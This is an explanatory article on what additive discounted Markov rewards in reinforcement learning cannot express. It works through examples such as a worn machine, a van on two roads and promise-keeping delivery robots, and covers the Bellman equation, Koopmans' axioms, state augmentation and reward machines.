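# What Additive Discounted Reward Prevents Reinforcement Learning Agents from Valuing

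## Rewards added up over time: what the standard objective assumes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, and over many trials it shifts towards actions that bring larger totals. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The objective is nearly always to maximise the total reward the agent can expect on average, with each reward counting for less the later it arrives. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, has proposed that all goals can be thought of in roughly this way, a claim known as the reward hypothesis.

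A discounted sum of rewards is a convenient but restrictive objective. A person may want a machine to stay consistent with its earlier choices, keep a promise, or share a benefit fairly among people over time, and some of these wishes cannot be expressed exactly in that form.

### A machine that wears out

Take a workshop owner with one machine, which is either good or worn. Each week the owner runs it or repairs it.

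| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | run | 4 | good or worn, with probability ½ each |
| good | repair | −2 | good |
| worn | run | 1 | worn |
| worn | repair | −2 | good |

This kind of model is called a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. The reward is a Markov reward, which means it depends only on the latest step (state, action, next state), so a repair costs 2 whether the previous repair was last week or last year. The owner's sequence of states and actions is called a history, or trajectory. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state. "Run when good, repair when worn" is stationary, but "repair every third week" is not, because the owner has to know which week it is.

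The return of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the machine survives its first week, wears out in the second, goes in for repair in the third and runs again in the fourth, giving rewards of 4, 4, −2 and 4. At γ = 0.9 the return over these four weeks is 4 + 3.6 − 1.62 + 2.916 = 8.896. At γ = 0.5 it is 4 + 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 6. A lower γ reduces the weight of later rewards faster. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 0.1% at γ = 0.5.

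The machine wears out at random, so the owner can choose a policy that makes some histories more likely but cannot choose the history itself. The standard objective, additive discounted reward, scores a policy by its expected return.

### The Bellman equation

Almost every algorithm in the field relies on one property of the discounted sum. Take γ out of every term after the first:

G = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

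The bracket is itself a return, counted from the next step. Now write V(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can reach from state s, R(s, a) for the reward of action a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that s′ comes next. Then

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It turns a plan for an endless future into one choice per state.

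For the machine at γ = 0.9, the solution is about 21.4 for the good state and 17.2 for the worn one, and the owner should repair a worn machine at once. Running it for one more week first would give 1 + 0.9 × 17.2, or about 16.5. If only γ changes, to 0.5, the values are 6 and 2, and the owner should never repair, because a repair would give −2 + 0.5 × 6 = 1, while running the worn machine forever gives 2.

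Value iteration can find these numbers by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution. If the guesses start at zero, the n-th pass gives the best return attainable in n remaining weeks. At γ = 0.9, running a worn machine is better than repairing it when two weeks remain (1.9 against 1.6), but repairing is better when three remain (3.6 against 2.7). The best action therefore depends on how many weeks are left if there is a known last week, but not if the process has no end.

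In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy always maximises the expected discounted return. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation refers only to the current state, so choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives a stationary policy. No policy with a memory can do better, because the agent faces the same probabilities and future rewards after any two histories that end in the same state.

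This fact limits which preferences a Markov reward can express. If a person wants behaviour that must depend on the past, no stationary policy is acceptable. Yet under any Markov reward on those states, some stationary policy will be among the optimal ones, so the reward fails to rank the acceptable policies above all others. Skalse and Abate (2024) give this as the intuition behind several of their impossibility proofs in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*.

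### Five assumptions in one formula

The objective bundles five assumptions, and a preference can fit some of them while breaking others.

1. One number per step. Money, safety and somebody's comfort all have to go into a single figure, and the designer fixes the exchange rates in advance.
2. Dependence on the latest step only. What happened earlier matters only through the present state.
3. Addition across time. The total is the sum of the parts, with no bonus for a good pattern and no penalty for a bad one.
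4. Geometric discounting. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ, early or late.
5. Averaging over chance. A policy that brings a return of 10 for certain ties with one that brings 0 or 20 on the toss of a coin.

Economists have other names for two of these assumptions. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed the economic model that uses the same formula in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. Their "consumption independence" corresponds to the rule about the latest step: a person's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight should not depend on whether she ate Italian last night. Their "utility independence" corresponds to addition. It rules out any preference for a steady life over one with large ups and downs and the same discounted total, and they remark that economists have rarely discussed or challenged it.

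The restaurant case can be fixed by state augmentation, which adds a record of the past to the state so that a history-dependent reward becomes a Markov reward on the larger state. Once the state includes last night's dinner, tonight's reward can depend on it and the Bellman equation applies again. In principle, recording the entire history would make any history-dependent reward Markov, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the history. Two states and two actions already allow up to 4¹⁰ ten-step histories, about a million, and an agent that never meets the same state twice can learn little from repetition. Practical versions therefore keep a summary, which can be a flag, a counter, or a reward machine. A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks relevant past events and gives rewards according to its own current state. A policy that is stationary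 on the larger state can then choose different actions in the same original state, depending on what happened earlier.

### From Samuelson to reinforcement learning

The formula is older than reinforcement learning, and the economist who introduced it did not much trust it. Earlier writers had explained saving and spending by a mixture of motives. John Rae, who made the subject a distinct one in 1834, named the wish to leave something to one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of pleasures close at hand. In 1937 Paul Samuelson, in an article of five pages, compressed all of this into one parameter, the discount rate. Samuelson's individual receives a sum of money at the start of a period and chooses the rate x at which to spend it from moment to moment, so as to maximise

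∫ U(x) e^(−πt) dt

where U is satisfaction at an instant and π a constant rate of discount. With time in whole steps, e^(−π) is γ.

According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson was trying to measure utility, and his theory of choice over time was a by-product. He wanted a scale on which differences in utility have meaning, and he needed people to spread income over time so that an economist could infer the scale from their behaviour. He assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity" and "in the first instance"; Fievet notes that no second instance follows. Near the end of the article, Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of discounted utility, since this supposes that satisfaction at every instant depends only on consumption at that instant. He also disavowed any connection between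 this kind of utility and welfare. In 1952 he gave an example against independence between periods, in which the wine a person drank yesterday, or will drink tomorrow, can affect today's choice between wine and milk.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from conditions on preferences over endless programmes of consumption and derived what Samuelson had assumed. The postulates require continuity, sensitivity to what happens in the first period, stationarity, no complementarity between periods, and a best and a worst programme. From these Koopmans proved that a person must be impatient, at least over broad classes of programmes. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, later corrected a technical flaw in the original axioms, which had unintentionally forced utility to be bounded. Their version relies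 mainly on two conditions. Let a, b, c and d stand for consumption in single periods, and x and y for consumption in all the periods that follow.

- Independence: (a, b, x) is at least as good as (c, d, x) exactly when (a, b, y) is at least as good as (c, d, y). The shared future does not matter.
- Stationarity: (a, x) is at least as good as (a, y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. Dropping a shared first period and moving the rest forward leaves the ranking alone. (This is a condition on preferences, and a different thing from a stationary policy.)

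In outline, independence, which stationarity extends to later periods, makes the value of a programme a sum u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …, with a separate function for each period. Stationarity also requires the functions u₂, u₃, …, moved one place forward, to rank programmes just as u₁, u₂, … do. Two such sums that rank all programmes alike can differ only in scale and in added constants, so each function is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, γ, plus a constant. With some further conditions on continuity and the remote future, Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all these conditions exactly when a discounted sum represents them.

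The theorem is useful mainly because it shows which conditions are open to objection. Anyone whose preferences do not fit a discounted sum must reject at least one of them, and there are ordinary reasons to do so. Under stationarity, a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31, an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*. Koopmans himself conceded that independence was not very realistic, since goods can complement each other across more than one period. Frederick and colleagues argue that economists took the axioms as an endorsement of the model that Koopmans never meant to give, and that the model had spread anyway because it was simple and resembled the compound interest formula. Becker and Boyd, surveying the alternatives known as recursive utility, also attribute the dominance of additive utility to the way it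 simplifies the mathematics.

Reinforcement learning took this form from dynamic programming, a method for planning in stages. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described a setting in which someone makes decisions at a series of times about a physical system described by a few state variables. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian decision process*, then studied a recurrence that arose from a problem of replacing equipment, similar to the worn machine above. The central idea is the principle of optimality, which says that the parts of an optimal solution must themselves be optimal. In the 1990s Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton combined this with learning. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, write that the new field kept all the structure of Bellman's equations and let the agent discover the effects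 of its actions while it computed.

### Why the form stayed

Discounting keeps endless sums of rewards finite. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity, so their totals can't be ranked. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20. Georgiev and colleagues call this use of discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and point out that the average reward per step would also stay bounded.

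The additive discounted form also allows algorithms with convergence guarantees. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step the agent moves the estimate a little towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q-learning needs no model of the world and no memory beyond the table. In a finite problem the estimates converge to the true values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, observe that the history of reward has had far more to do with this kind of computational convenience than with what rewards can express.

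Exponential discounting also makes an agent dynamically consistent: the plan it prefers today is still the one it prefers when the time comes to carry it out. Samuelson noticed in 1937 that someone who stops halfway and discounts afresh from the new date will make the same choices as before. This is because k steps later every remaining weight has grown by the same factor, 1/γᵏ, which cannot change a ranking. Other discount curves lack this property. Suppose a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t), and the agent must choose between 10 at step 5 and 15 at step 6. At step 0 it prefers the later reward (2.14 against 1.67), but at step 5 it prefers the earlier one (10 against 7.5) and abandons its plan.

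Convergence and consistency are advantages of the standard form, and anyone who gives it up has to get them another way, but they are not evidence that the form fits what people want.

### Two standards for expressing a preference

Whether a reward can express a given preference depends on how much one asks of it. Skalse and Abate distinguish two standards.

The weaker one requires only that the desired policy be optimal. This is always possible for a stationary deterministic policy, and the construction is simple. The reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. The desired policy then receives the maximum reward at every step, and any policy that departs from it in a state it reaches receives less in total. But a designer who can write down this reward already knows what the agent should do in every state, which is usually what the training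 was meant to find out.

The stronger standard requires the reward to reproduce a policy ordering, a ranking of all policies from better to worse. The worn machine example shows how much the two standards can differ. The table lists expected returns at γ = 0.9 for a machine that starts in good condition, under the owner's actual earnings and under the reward that assigns 1 to each prescribed action.

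| Policy | Earnings | Prescribed-action reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run when good, repair when worn | 21.4 | 10 |
| Always run | 15.5 | 1.8 |
| Repair when worn; when good, toss a coin between running and repairing | 4.5 | 5.9 |

Both rewards have the same best policy, but they rank the other two policies in opposite order. An owner who never repairs the machine still earns a decent income, while one who keeps repairing a good machine wastes most of the money. The prescribed-action reward ranks never repairing lower because it counts departures from the prescribed actions, regardless of how much each one costs.

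Skalse and Abate argue for judging a reward by how it orders all policies, not just by which policies it makes optimal. The rest of the ordering would not matter if training always reached the optimum, but in complex environments it usually doesn't. Their example is robotics, where finding a globally optimal policy is typically infeasible. The algorithm stops at an imperfect policy, and the reward determines which imperfections it tolerates on the way there.

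The stronger standard is hard to meet because a Markov reward gives the designer few numbers to choose. For any policy, let m(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted by γ. The expected return is then Σ m(s, a)R(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs. The machine has four such pairs, so the designer has to rank infinitely many policies by choosing only four numbers. Two policies with the same m have the same expected return under every Markov reward, however different their histories are.

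A complete ordering is arguably more than anybody needs, since misranking two terrible policies does no harm if training never comes near either of them. Even when a reward function cannot express an ordering exactly, the best approximation could be close or poor, and Skalse and Abate list bounds on that loss as a question for further work.

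## Always moving the same way: choices that must match earlier choices

A robot on a square grid can move left, right, up or down. Its designer does not mind which direction it takes but wants it to move the same way in every cell, so going left in some cells and up in others is not acceptable. If the state consists only of the robot's position, no Markov reward puts the four policies that always move in one direction above all the others. The example comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), a study of which tasks such rewards can express.

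Suppose the robot can start in any cell. "Always left" is an optimal policy only if moving left is optimal in every cell, and the same goes for the other three directions. If all four policies are optimal, every move is optimal in every cell. The task then fails, because a robot that turns at every step earns as much reward as one that never turns. Under the Bellman equation, whether a move is optimal depends on the cell and on what can follow, not on how the robot got there.

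### Two roads between two depots

A smaller world allows a complete proof. A van shuttles between two depots, North and South, taking either the coast road or the hill road on each trip. The owner wants the van to go out one way and come back the other, so that it passes the villages on both roads, but does not care which road it takes out.

The four rewards to choose are n₁ and n₂ for taking the coast and hill roads from North, and s₁ and s₂ for taking them from South. The van starts at North and each reward it earns recurs every second trip, so every policy's return is its discounted total over the first two trips divided by 1 − γ².

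| Road from North | Road from South | Acceptable? | Return × (1 − γ²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| coast | hill | yes | n₁ + γs₂ |
| hill | coast | yes | n₂ + γs₁ |
| coast | coast | no | n₁ + γs₁ |
| hill | hill | no | n₂ + γs₂ |

The two acceptable rows add up to n₁ + n₂ + γ(s₁ + s₂), and so do the two unacceptable rows. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the first total would have to be larger than the second, which is impossible for any choice of rewards and any γ. The opposite task, keeping to one road and never mixing, fails for the same reason.

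The cause is addition, not discounting. Even if γ is 1 and the van stops after one round trip, the two pairs of rows have equal totals, because the coast road out of North contributes the same amount whichever road the van takes back. Multiplying the two rewards of a round trip would work. If the coast road is worth 1 from North and −1 from South, and the hill road is worth −1 from North and 1 from South, the product is 1 for both acceptable round trips and −1 for the other two.

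The failure also doesn't depend on the van's simple geography. When two policies are both optimal and both visit every state, an agent can take its action from either policy in each state and still be optimal. Abel and colleagues state that the two-state task is inexpressible for all transition probabilities and every γ, so a designer who could change the transition probabilities or γ as well as the reward still couldn't express it.

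The owner could give up the free choice and use a prescribed-action reward for one acceptable policy. The van then gets 1 for taking the coast road from North or the hill road from South, and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the coast–hill policy has a return of 10. The hill–coast policy, which the owner likes just as much, has a return of 0, while the two policies the owner rejects have returns of 5.3 and 4.7.

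### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues want a notion of task that is richer than a single best policy. In a textbook grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish between walking into the fire and standing at the start forever. They consider three kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies, which should all be better than every policy outside the set.
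- A policy ordering, which may be partial, so that the designer can rank some policies and leave others uncompared.
- An ordering of histories of a fixed length, also possibly partial. One of their examples is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else just get to a subgoal in under twenty.

All the policies here are deterministic and stationary. A reward expresses a task if the expected returns from the start state, or the returns of the histories, agree with every comparison in the task.

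Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that, for each of the three kinds of task, some worlds have tasks that no Markov reward can express. The van's task proves all three parts. It is both a set of acceptable policies and a policy ordering with two ranks. Its four possible round trips also give an ordering of two-step histories, and the same sum shows that no Markov reward can express that ordering. The theorem does not imply that every world contains such a task, although Abel and Ho informally restate it that way. A world with a single state is a counterexample, because a policy there is just one action, and a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

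A set of acceptable policies can be judged by either of two criteria. Under the strict one, which Abel and colleagues treat as standard, all acceptable policies must tie for the best return. Under the looser one, their returns may differ, provided each is better than every unacceptable policy. Suppose the van's owner objects only to taking the hill road both ways. If the other three policies tie, then by the sums in the table the hill–hill policy must tie with them too, so no Markov reward meets the strict criterion. A reward of 1 for each trip by the coast road and 0 for each trip by the hill road meets the looser one. Of the 15 non-empty sets of policies in the van's world, Markov rewards can express 9 under the strict criterion and 13 under the looser one. The two sets that fail both are "different roads" and "always the same road".

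### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

If the designer knows the transition probabilities of a finite world, a linear program can settle whether a suitable reward exists and find one if it does. The expected return Σ m(s, a)R(s, a) is linear in the rewards, and the world and the policy determine the discounted counts m, so each comparison in the task becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies under the strict criterion, the method of Abel and colleagues goes as follows:

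1. List the "fringe": every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Compute m for each acceptable policy and each fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and every fringe policy to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. (The rewards need some bound, since doubling them all doubles ε.) If the largest ε is above zero, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

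The program can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. Any such path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through the fringe. The starting policy is therefore no better than some fringe policy, which is already worse than every acceptable one.

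For the van, the fringe consists of "always coast" and "always hill". Each must have a return at least ε lower than each acceptable policy, so the two acceptable returns must add up to at least 2ε more than the two fringe returns. But the two sums are equal, so ε cannot be positive.

The same reasoning gives a test that needs no computation. If a set is expressible, any policy in it can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. This set fails the test because "always left" and "always up" differ in every cell, and every policy in between is unacceptable.

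The method runs in time polynomial in the length of the designer's task description, which can be enormous. A world with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, and a complete ordering would have to include them all. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem becomes NP-hard if rewards may take only finitely many values, so there is probably no efficient general method for it.

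Abel and colleagues also show that a task may be expressible in each of two worlds even though no single reward expresses it in both. In their example, the two actions swap effects between the worlds, so the desired actions keep the agent in one state in the first world and in the other state in the second. The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. The example needs that restriction, because a reward of 1 for each desired action would work in both worlds. They suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that also depend on actions, but they do not prove it.

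### States the agent never reaches

A second counterexample in the paper also has two states, but the agent never reaches the second one. The only acceptable policy prescribes one action in the start state and another in the unreached state. A policy that differs only in the unreached state has the same expected return under every reward, so no reward can make the acceptable policy strictly better.

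This case is less troubling than the van example. The two policies produce identical histories, so a designer watching the agent could never tell them apart. Anyone who cares what the agent would do in the unreached state can break the tie by sometimes starting the agent there.

The same-direction task can also fail in this mild way. If the robot always starts in one known cell, the designer can reward it for moving outward along the straight lines from that cell. Every policy with the maximum return then goes straight, and the only remaining ties involve cells the robot never visits. This is why the robot could start anywhere in the opening argument.

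In a summary for DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) use a grid task that avoids the problem. The robot must go all the way around an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both acceptable policies visit every cell on the circuit, so if both are optimal, both directions are optimal in every cell. On a three-by-three grid with a blocked centre, the circuit has eight cells, which gives 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign a direction to each cell. All 256 policies are then optimal, including those that send the robot back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever.

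### How common are inexpressible tasks?

Abel and colleagues ran the linear program on random tasks in small worlds, with 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. By default, a world had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and γ = 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They then varied the number of states, the number of actions, γ, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the sets, and how much the policies in a set differed.

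The expressible share was below 100% in nearly all cases and was higher under the looser criterion. It fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as the acceptable policies became more varied. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the worlds they chose.

With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of them. If every policy visits every state, a pair is expressible exactly when its two policies differ in a single state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10%. Under the strict criterion, 108 of the 85,320 sets of three are expressible, or about 0.1%.

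These low shares are evidence that inexpressible tasks are not confined to contrived cases, but they are a poor guide to how often a designer will run into one, because hardly anyone wants a randomly drawn pair of policies. Real tasks often leave the agent free in some states regardless of what it does in others, and Markov rewards handle this well. They fail when the right choice in one state depends on the choice in another.

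In a further experiment, a Q-learning agent trained on the textbook grid with the goal and the fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a safe sideways move and relied on slips to make progress. The agent quickly learned one of these policies with a reward from the linear program, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. This confirms that an agent can learn from the designed reward, though the comparison favours that reward because the designer had put a description of the right behaviour into it.

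### Remembering the first direction

The robot's task becomes expressible once the state includes a little of the past. In *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied how to convey a history-dependent reward to an agent that looks only at the current state. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes one general form of state augmentation, which pairs each state of the world with the current state of an automaton that tracks the relevant events.

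For the grid, the automaton only has to store the first direction taken. The new state is (x, y, d), where d starts as "none" and the first move sets it to left, right, up or down. That move earns 1, and every later move earns 1 if it matches d and 0 otherwise. A robot that keeps going the same way has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9, and a robot that first turns at step t loses at least γᵗ. All four directions now tie for the best return, and every history with a turn has a lower return.

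The memory makes the state space five times larger, so a three-by-three grid goes from 9 states to 45. The van needs to store only the last road it took, and can earn a reward of 1 whenever it takes the other road.

The agent itself has to observe the memory, d. If the reward depends on d but the robot observes only its position, the same move in the same cell will sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and Q-learning's table will average the two. Even if the robot observes d, a plain table treats (x, y, left) and (x, y, up) as unrelated states, so the robot has to learn to keep going separately for each direction.

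The new reward also expresses a slightly different task. A robot that goes left whenever it starts in one cell and up whenever it starts in another isn't following any of the original four policies, but it now gets the maximum because each of its histories is consistent. If the designer wants the same direction in every run, the memory has to carry over from one run to the next.

Theorem 4.1 is a less serious limit when the designer can change the state. A designer who can add a variable can treat a failure of the linear program as a sign that the state is missing something, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, recommends the algorithms for detecting an inadequate state. But the original paper takes the states and actions as given, and notes that a designer may know far more about the task than the agent can perceive or represent.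 If the agent has no room for the extra variable, the designer has to settle for one of the acceptable directions or tolerate some turning.

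## Keeping a promise: obligations created by past acts

A promise can change what an agent ought to do later without changing anything else in the world. Suppose two delivery robots share a depot. At step 0, robot A is overloaded, and robot B offers to carry one of its parcels if A promises to carry one for B at step 10. B's help would add 4 to A's reward, and returning the favour would subtract 3. Whether or not A accepts the offer, B has a parcel waiting at step 10, and A can carry it or refuse.

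The designer wants A to carry the parcel if it promised to. Otherwise, A should be free to refuse and avoid losing 3 units of reward.

Suppose the state at step 10 is the same whether or not A made the promise. Let p be the reward for carrying B's parcel in that state, and d the reward for refusing. The designer needs p > d if A promised and d > p if it didn't, but a Markov reward gives the same p and d in both cases. It therefore cannot penalise only a robot that breaks its promise. A penalty for refusing also applies to a robot that made no promise, and a penalty for promising at step 0 also applies to a robot that keeps its promise.

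*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a close parallel, in which a robot should make coffee only if somebody has ordered it. Without a record of orders, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people order it and how large the penalty is for making it. Adding a variable that tracks whether there is an unfilled order solves this problem.

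One bit is also enough to record the promise. The bit switches on when A promises and off when the matter is settled, and the designer adds a penalty of 5 for refusing while the bit is on.

| Earlier act | Act at step 10 | Reward at step 10, no memory | Reward at step 10, with the bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| promised | carries | p | −3 |
| promised | refuses | d | −5 |
| no promise | carries | p | −3 |
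| no promise | refuses | d | 0 |

A robot that owes a favour now does best to repay it, and one that owes nothing does best to refuse. At γ = 0.9, promising and repaying has a return of 4 − 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.95, compared with 0 for turning the offer down.

Sometimes a past act leaves a trace in the current state. If B's help left A with a fuller battery at step 10, the designer could tie the penalty to the battery level. But a battery can be full for other reasons, and the penalty would give A an incentive to drain it.

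### A reward machine for the promise

A reward machine is a standard way to represent this kind of memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a finite set of machine states (one initial, some possibly final), a set of events, and two functions. Given the current machine state and an event, one function determines the next machine state and the other the reward. A separate labelling function provides the machine's input by assigning an event to each step the agent takes.

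The machine for the promise has two states, "free" and "owing", and starts in "free".

| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| free | A accepts help and promises | 4 | owing |
| free | A carries B's parcel | −3 | free |
| free | any other step | 0 | free |
| owing | A carries B's parcel at step 10 | −3 | free |
| owing | A refuses at step 10 | −5 | free |
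| owing | any other step | 0 | owing |

As with the grid robot's memory of its first direction, the agent chooses its action based on the pair (world state, machine state), so a world with 500 states and a machine with two gives 1,000 pairs. The table assumes that the world's state includes the step number. Otherwise the machine has to count down the steps itself, which takes ten "owing" states instead of one.

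The idea predates the term "reward machine". In 1996, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's *Rewarding Behaviors* attached values to formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before, after or until something else. Their algorithm was for planning, where the model is known. It turns a decision process with such rewards into an equivalent Markov decision process, whose optimal policy is also optimal for the original. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 and developed them further in 2022, so that a learning agent could use the automaton's structure to learn from fewer trials.

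*Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) summarises three algorithms for reward machines. The baseline is ordinary Q-learning on the pairs. In the hierarchical version, one policy chooses which machine state to reach next, and others learn how to reach it. The third algorithm uses counterfactual experiences. When a free robot refuses at step 10 and receives 0, the algorithm uses the machine to work out that an owing robot would have received −5, and updates both entries in its table. A can therefore learn the penalty for breaking a promise without ever breaking one.

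### Several debts, unknown rules and neural memory

A finite machine can count the favours a robot owes only up to a fixed limit. It needs two states to track a single favour and six to track up to five. Varricchione and colleagues add a stack, a pile of symbols in which the machine can read and remove only the top one. The machine could add a symbol for each favour A receives and remove one for each favour A returns. With a different symbol for each creditor, the stack would also record whom A owes, but A would have to repay the latest creditor first.

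One experiment comes close to repaying an unknown number of favours. The agent has to observe event A repeatedly until event B appears, and then observe event C exactly as many times as it observed A. Two agents used a stack, and two used a rival design with numeric counters. The stack agent that saw only the top of the stack learned the task, and so did the counter agent trained with counterfactual experiences. The stack agent that saw the whole stack and the counter agent trained with plain Q-learning began to improve only towards the end of training.

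In another experiment, the agent had to find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. The top-only agent succeeded on grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20, but the full-stack agent succeeded only on the 5×5 grid. The number of possible stacks grows exponentially with episode length, while the top symbol is always one of four directions.

This assumes that somebody can write the machine down. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents an early method for learning the machine from experience, together with the policy. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) adapt it in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* to worlds where the past changes the effects of actions instead of the rewards. In their simulated gene therapy, a patient's symptoms start to decline only after the agent has visited certain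 gene sites in the right order. The method recovered the correct automaton and did as well as an agent that was given the rule from the start. Q-learning without memory failed to trigger the decline in 58% of evaluation episodes. However, the method needs a designer to specify signs that can occur only before the change or only after it.

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that if two models give the same probability to everything a recorded policy could have produced, no amount of data from that policy changes the odds between them. Records of a robot that always kept its promises therefore can't show whether breaking one carries a penalty. A single broken promise could show this, and their algorithm identifies experiments like this that are missing from the data.

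In larger worlds, a neural network replaces the table. In *DeepDFA*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) build an automaton into the network as a layer trained with the rest, and report better results than with the usual neural memories or transformers. Varricchione and colleagues compared agents in a continuous world on a task of touching numbered balls in an order that depended on earlier touches. On the larger map, only the agent with a reward machine learned the task. An agent with a recurrent network, which must learn what to remember, did not.

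A penalty can also stop a network from learning what to remember. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested five neural memories on a grid with an invisible path. Adding a small penalty for each step off the path left the best policy unchanged, but it reduced every agent's success rate to zero unless the agent also received a bonus for exploring.

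A penalty for broken promises might do similar damage by leading the robot to stop promising before it learns to repay. Suppose the penalty is 30 and an untrained robot refuses to repay half the time at step 10. Promising then has an expected return of 4 − 0.349 × 16.5, or about −1.8, although promising and always repaying would still return 2.95.

### Cheap debts and debts without a date

Now suppose B's help is worth only 2 to A. Returning the help still reduces A's reward by 3, so A would lose 1 on the exchange before discounting. But at step 0, A discounts the loss of 3 at step 10 to 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, so it makes the promise for a discounted gain of 0.95. A also keeps the promise, because exponential discounting makes it dynamically consistent. (An agent can abandon its earlier plans when it combines aims with different discount factors.) However, A makes such promises too readily,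 and more so the later it has to return the help. If it had to do so at step 50, the same loss would count as only about 0.015 at step 0.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what γ stands for. If there is a 10% chance at every step that the depot closes for good, a debt due in ten steps is a smaller expected loss than one due now. If an engineer chose 0.9 to make the algorithm converge, A underrates the debt. When the due date is fixed, the designer can correct for this by subtracting an extra 1.95 from A's reward when it makes the promise. A will then accept help only if it is worth more than 3. The bit of memory doesn't help with this correction, and the right penalty is different for every delay.

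The problem is worse when a promise has no deadline. Suppose B asks A to return the favour "whenever you can". Returning it now reduces A's total discounted reward by 3, returning it one step later by 2.7, and two steps later by 2.43. Each step of delay shrinks the loss by another tenth, and never returning the favour avoids the loss entirely, so A never returns it. The machine stays in the "owing" state forever, and the penalty of 5 never applies because A has not broken its promise at any step.

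A large enough fee for every step the debt is outstanding would make A pay. With a fee f, waiting one step and then paying costs f + 2.7 instead of 3, so A pays at once if f is above 0.3 and never pays if it is below. The threshold is 10% of the debt, an interest rate that exactly offsets the discount. But as long as the cost of repaying stays at 3, no fee makes A do roughly what B asked, which is to wait a reasonable while and then pay.

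### A price or an obligation

Suppose a rush order worth g to A comes in at step 10, and A can take it only by refusing B. Keeping the promise gives −3 and breaking it gives g − 5, so A breaks its promise whenever g is above 2. A penalty of 54 would raise the threshold to 51, but under any finite penalty A will still break its promise if g is large enough. If A treated the promise as a binding obligation, it would rank keeping the promise above breaking it however large g is. Such a strict priority conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

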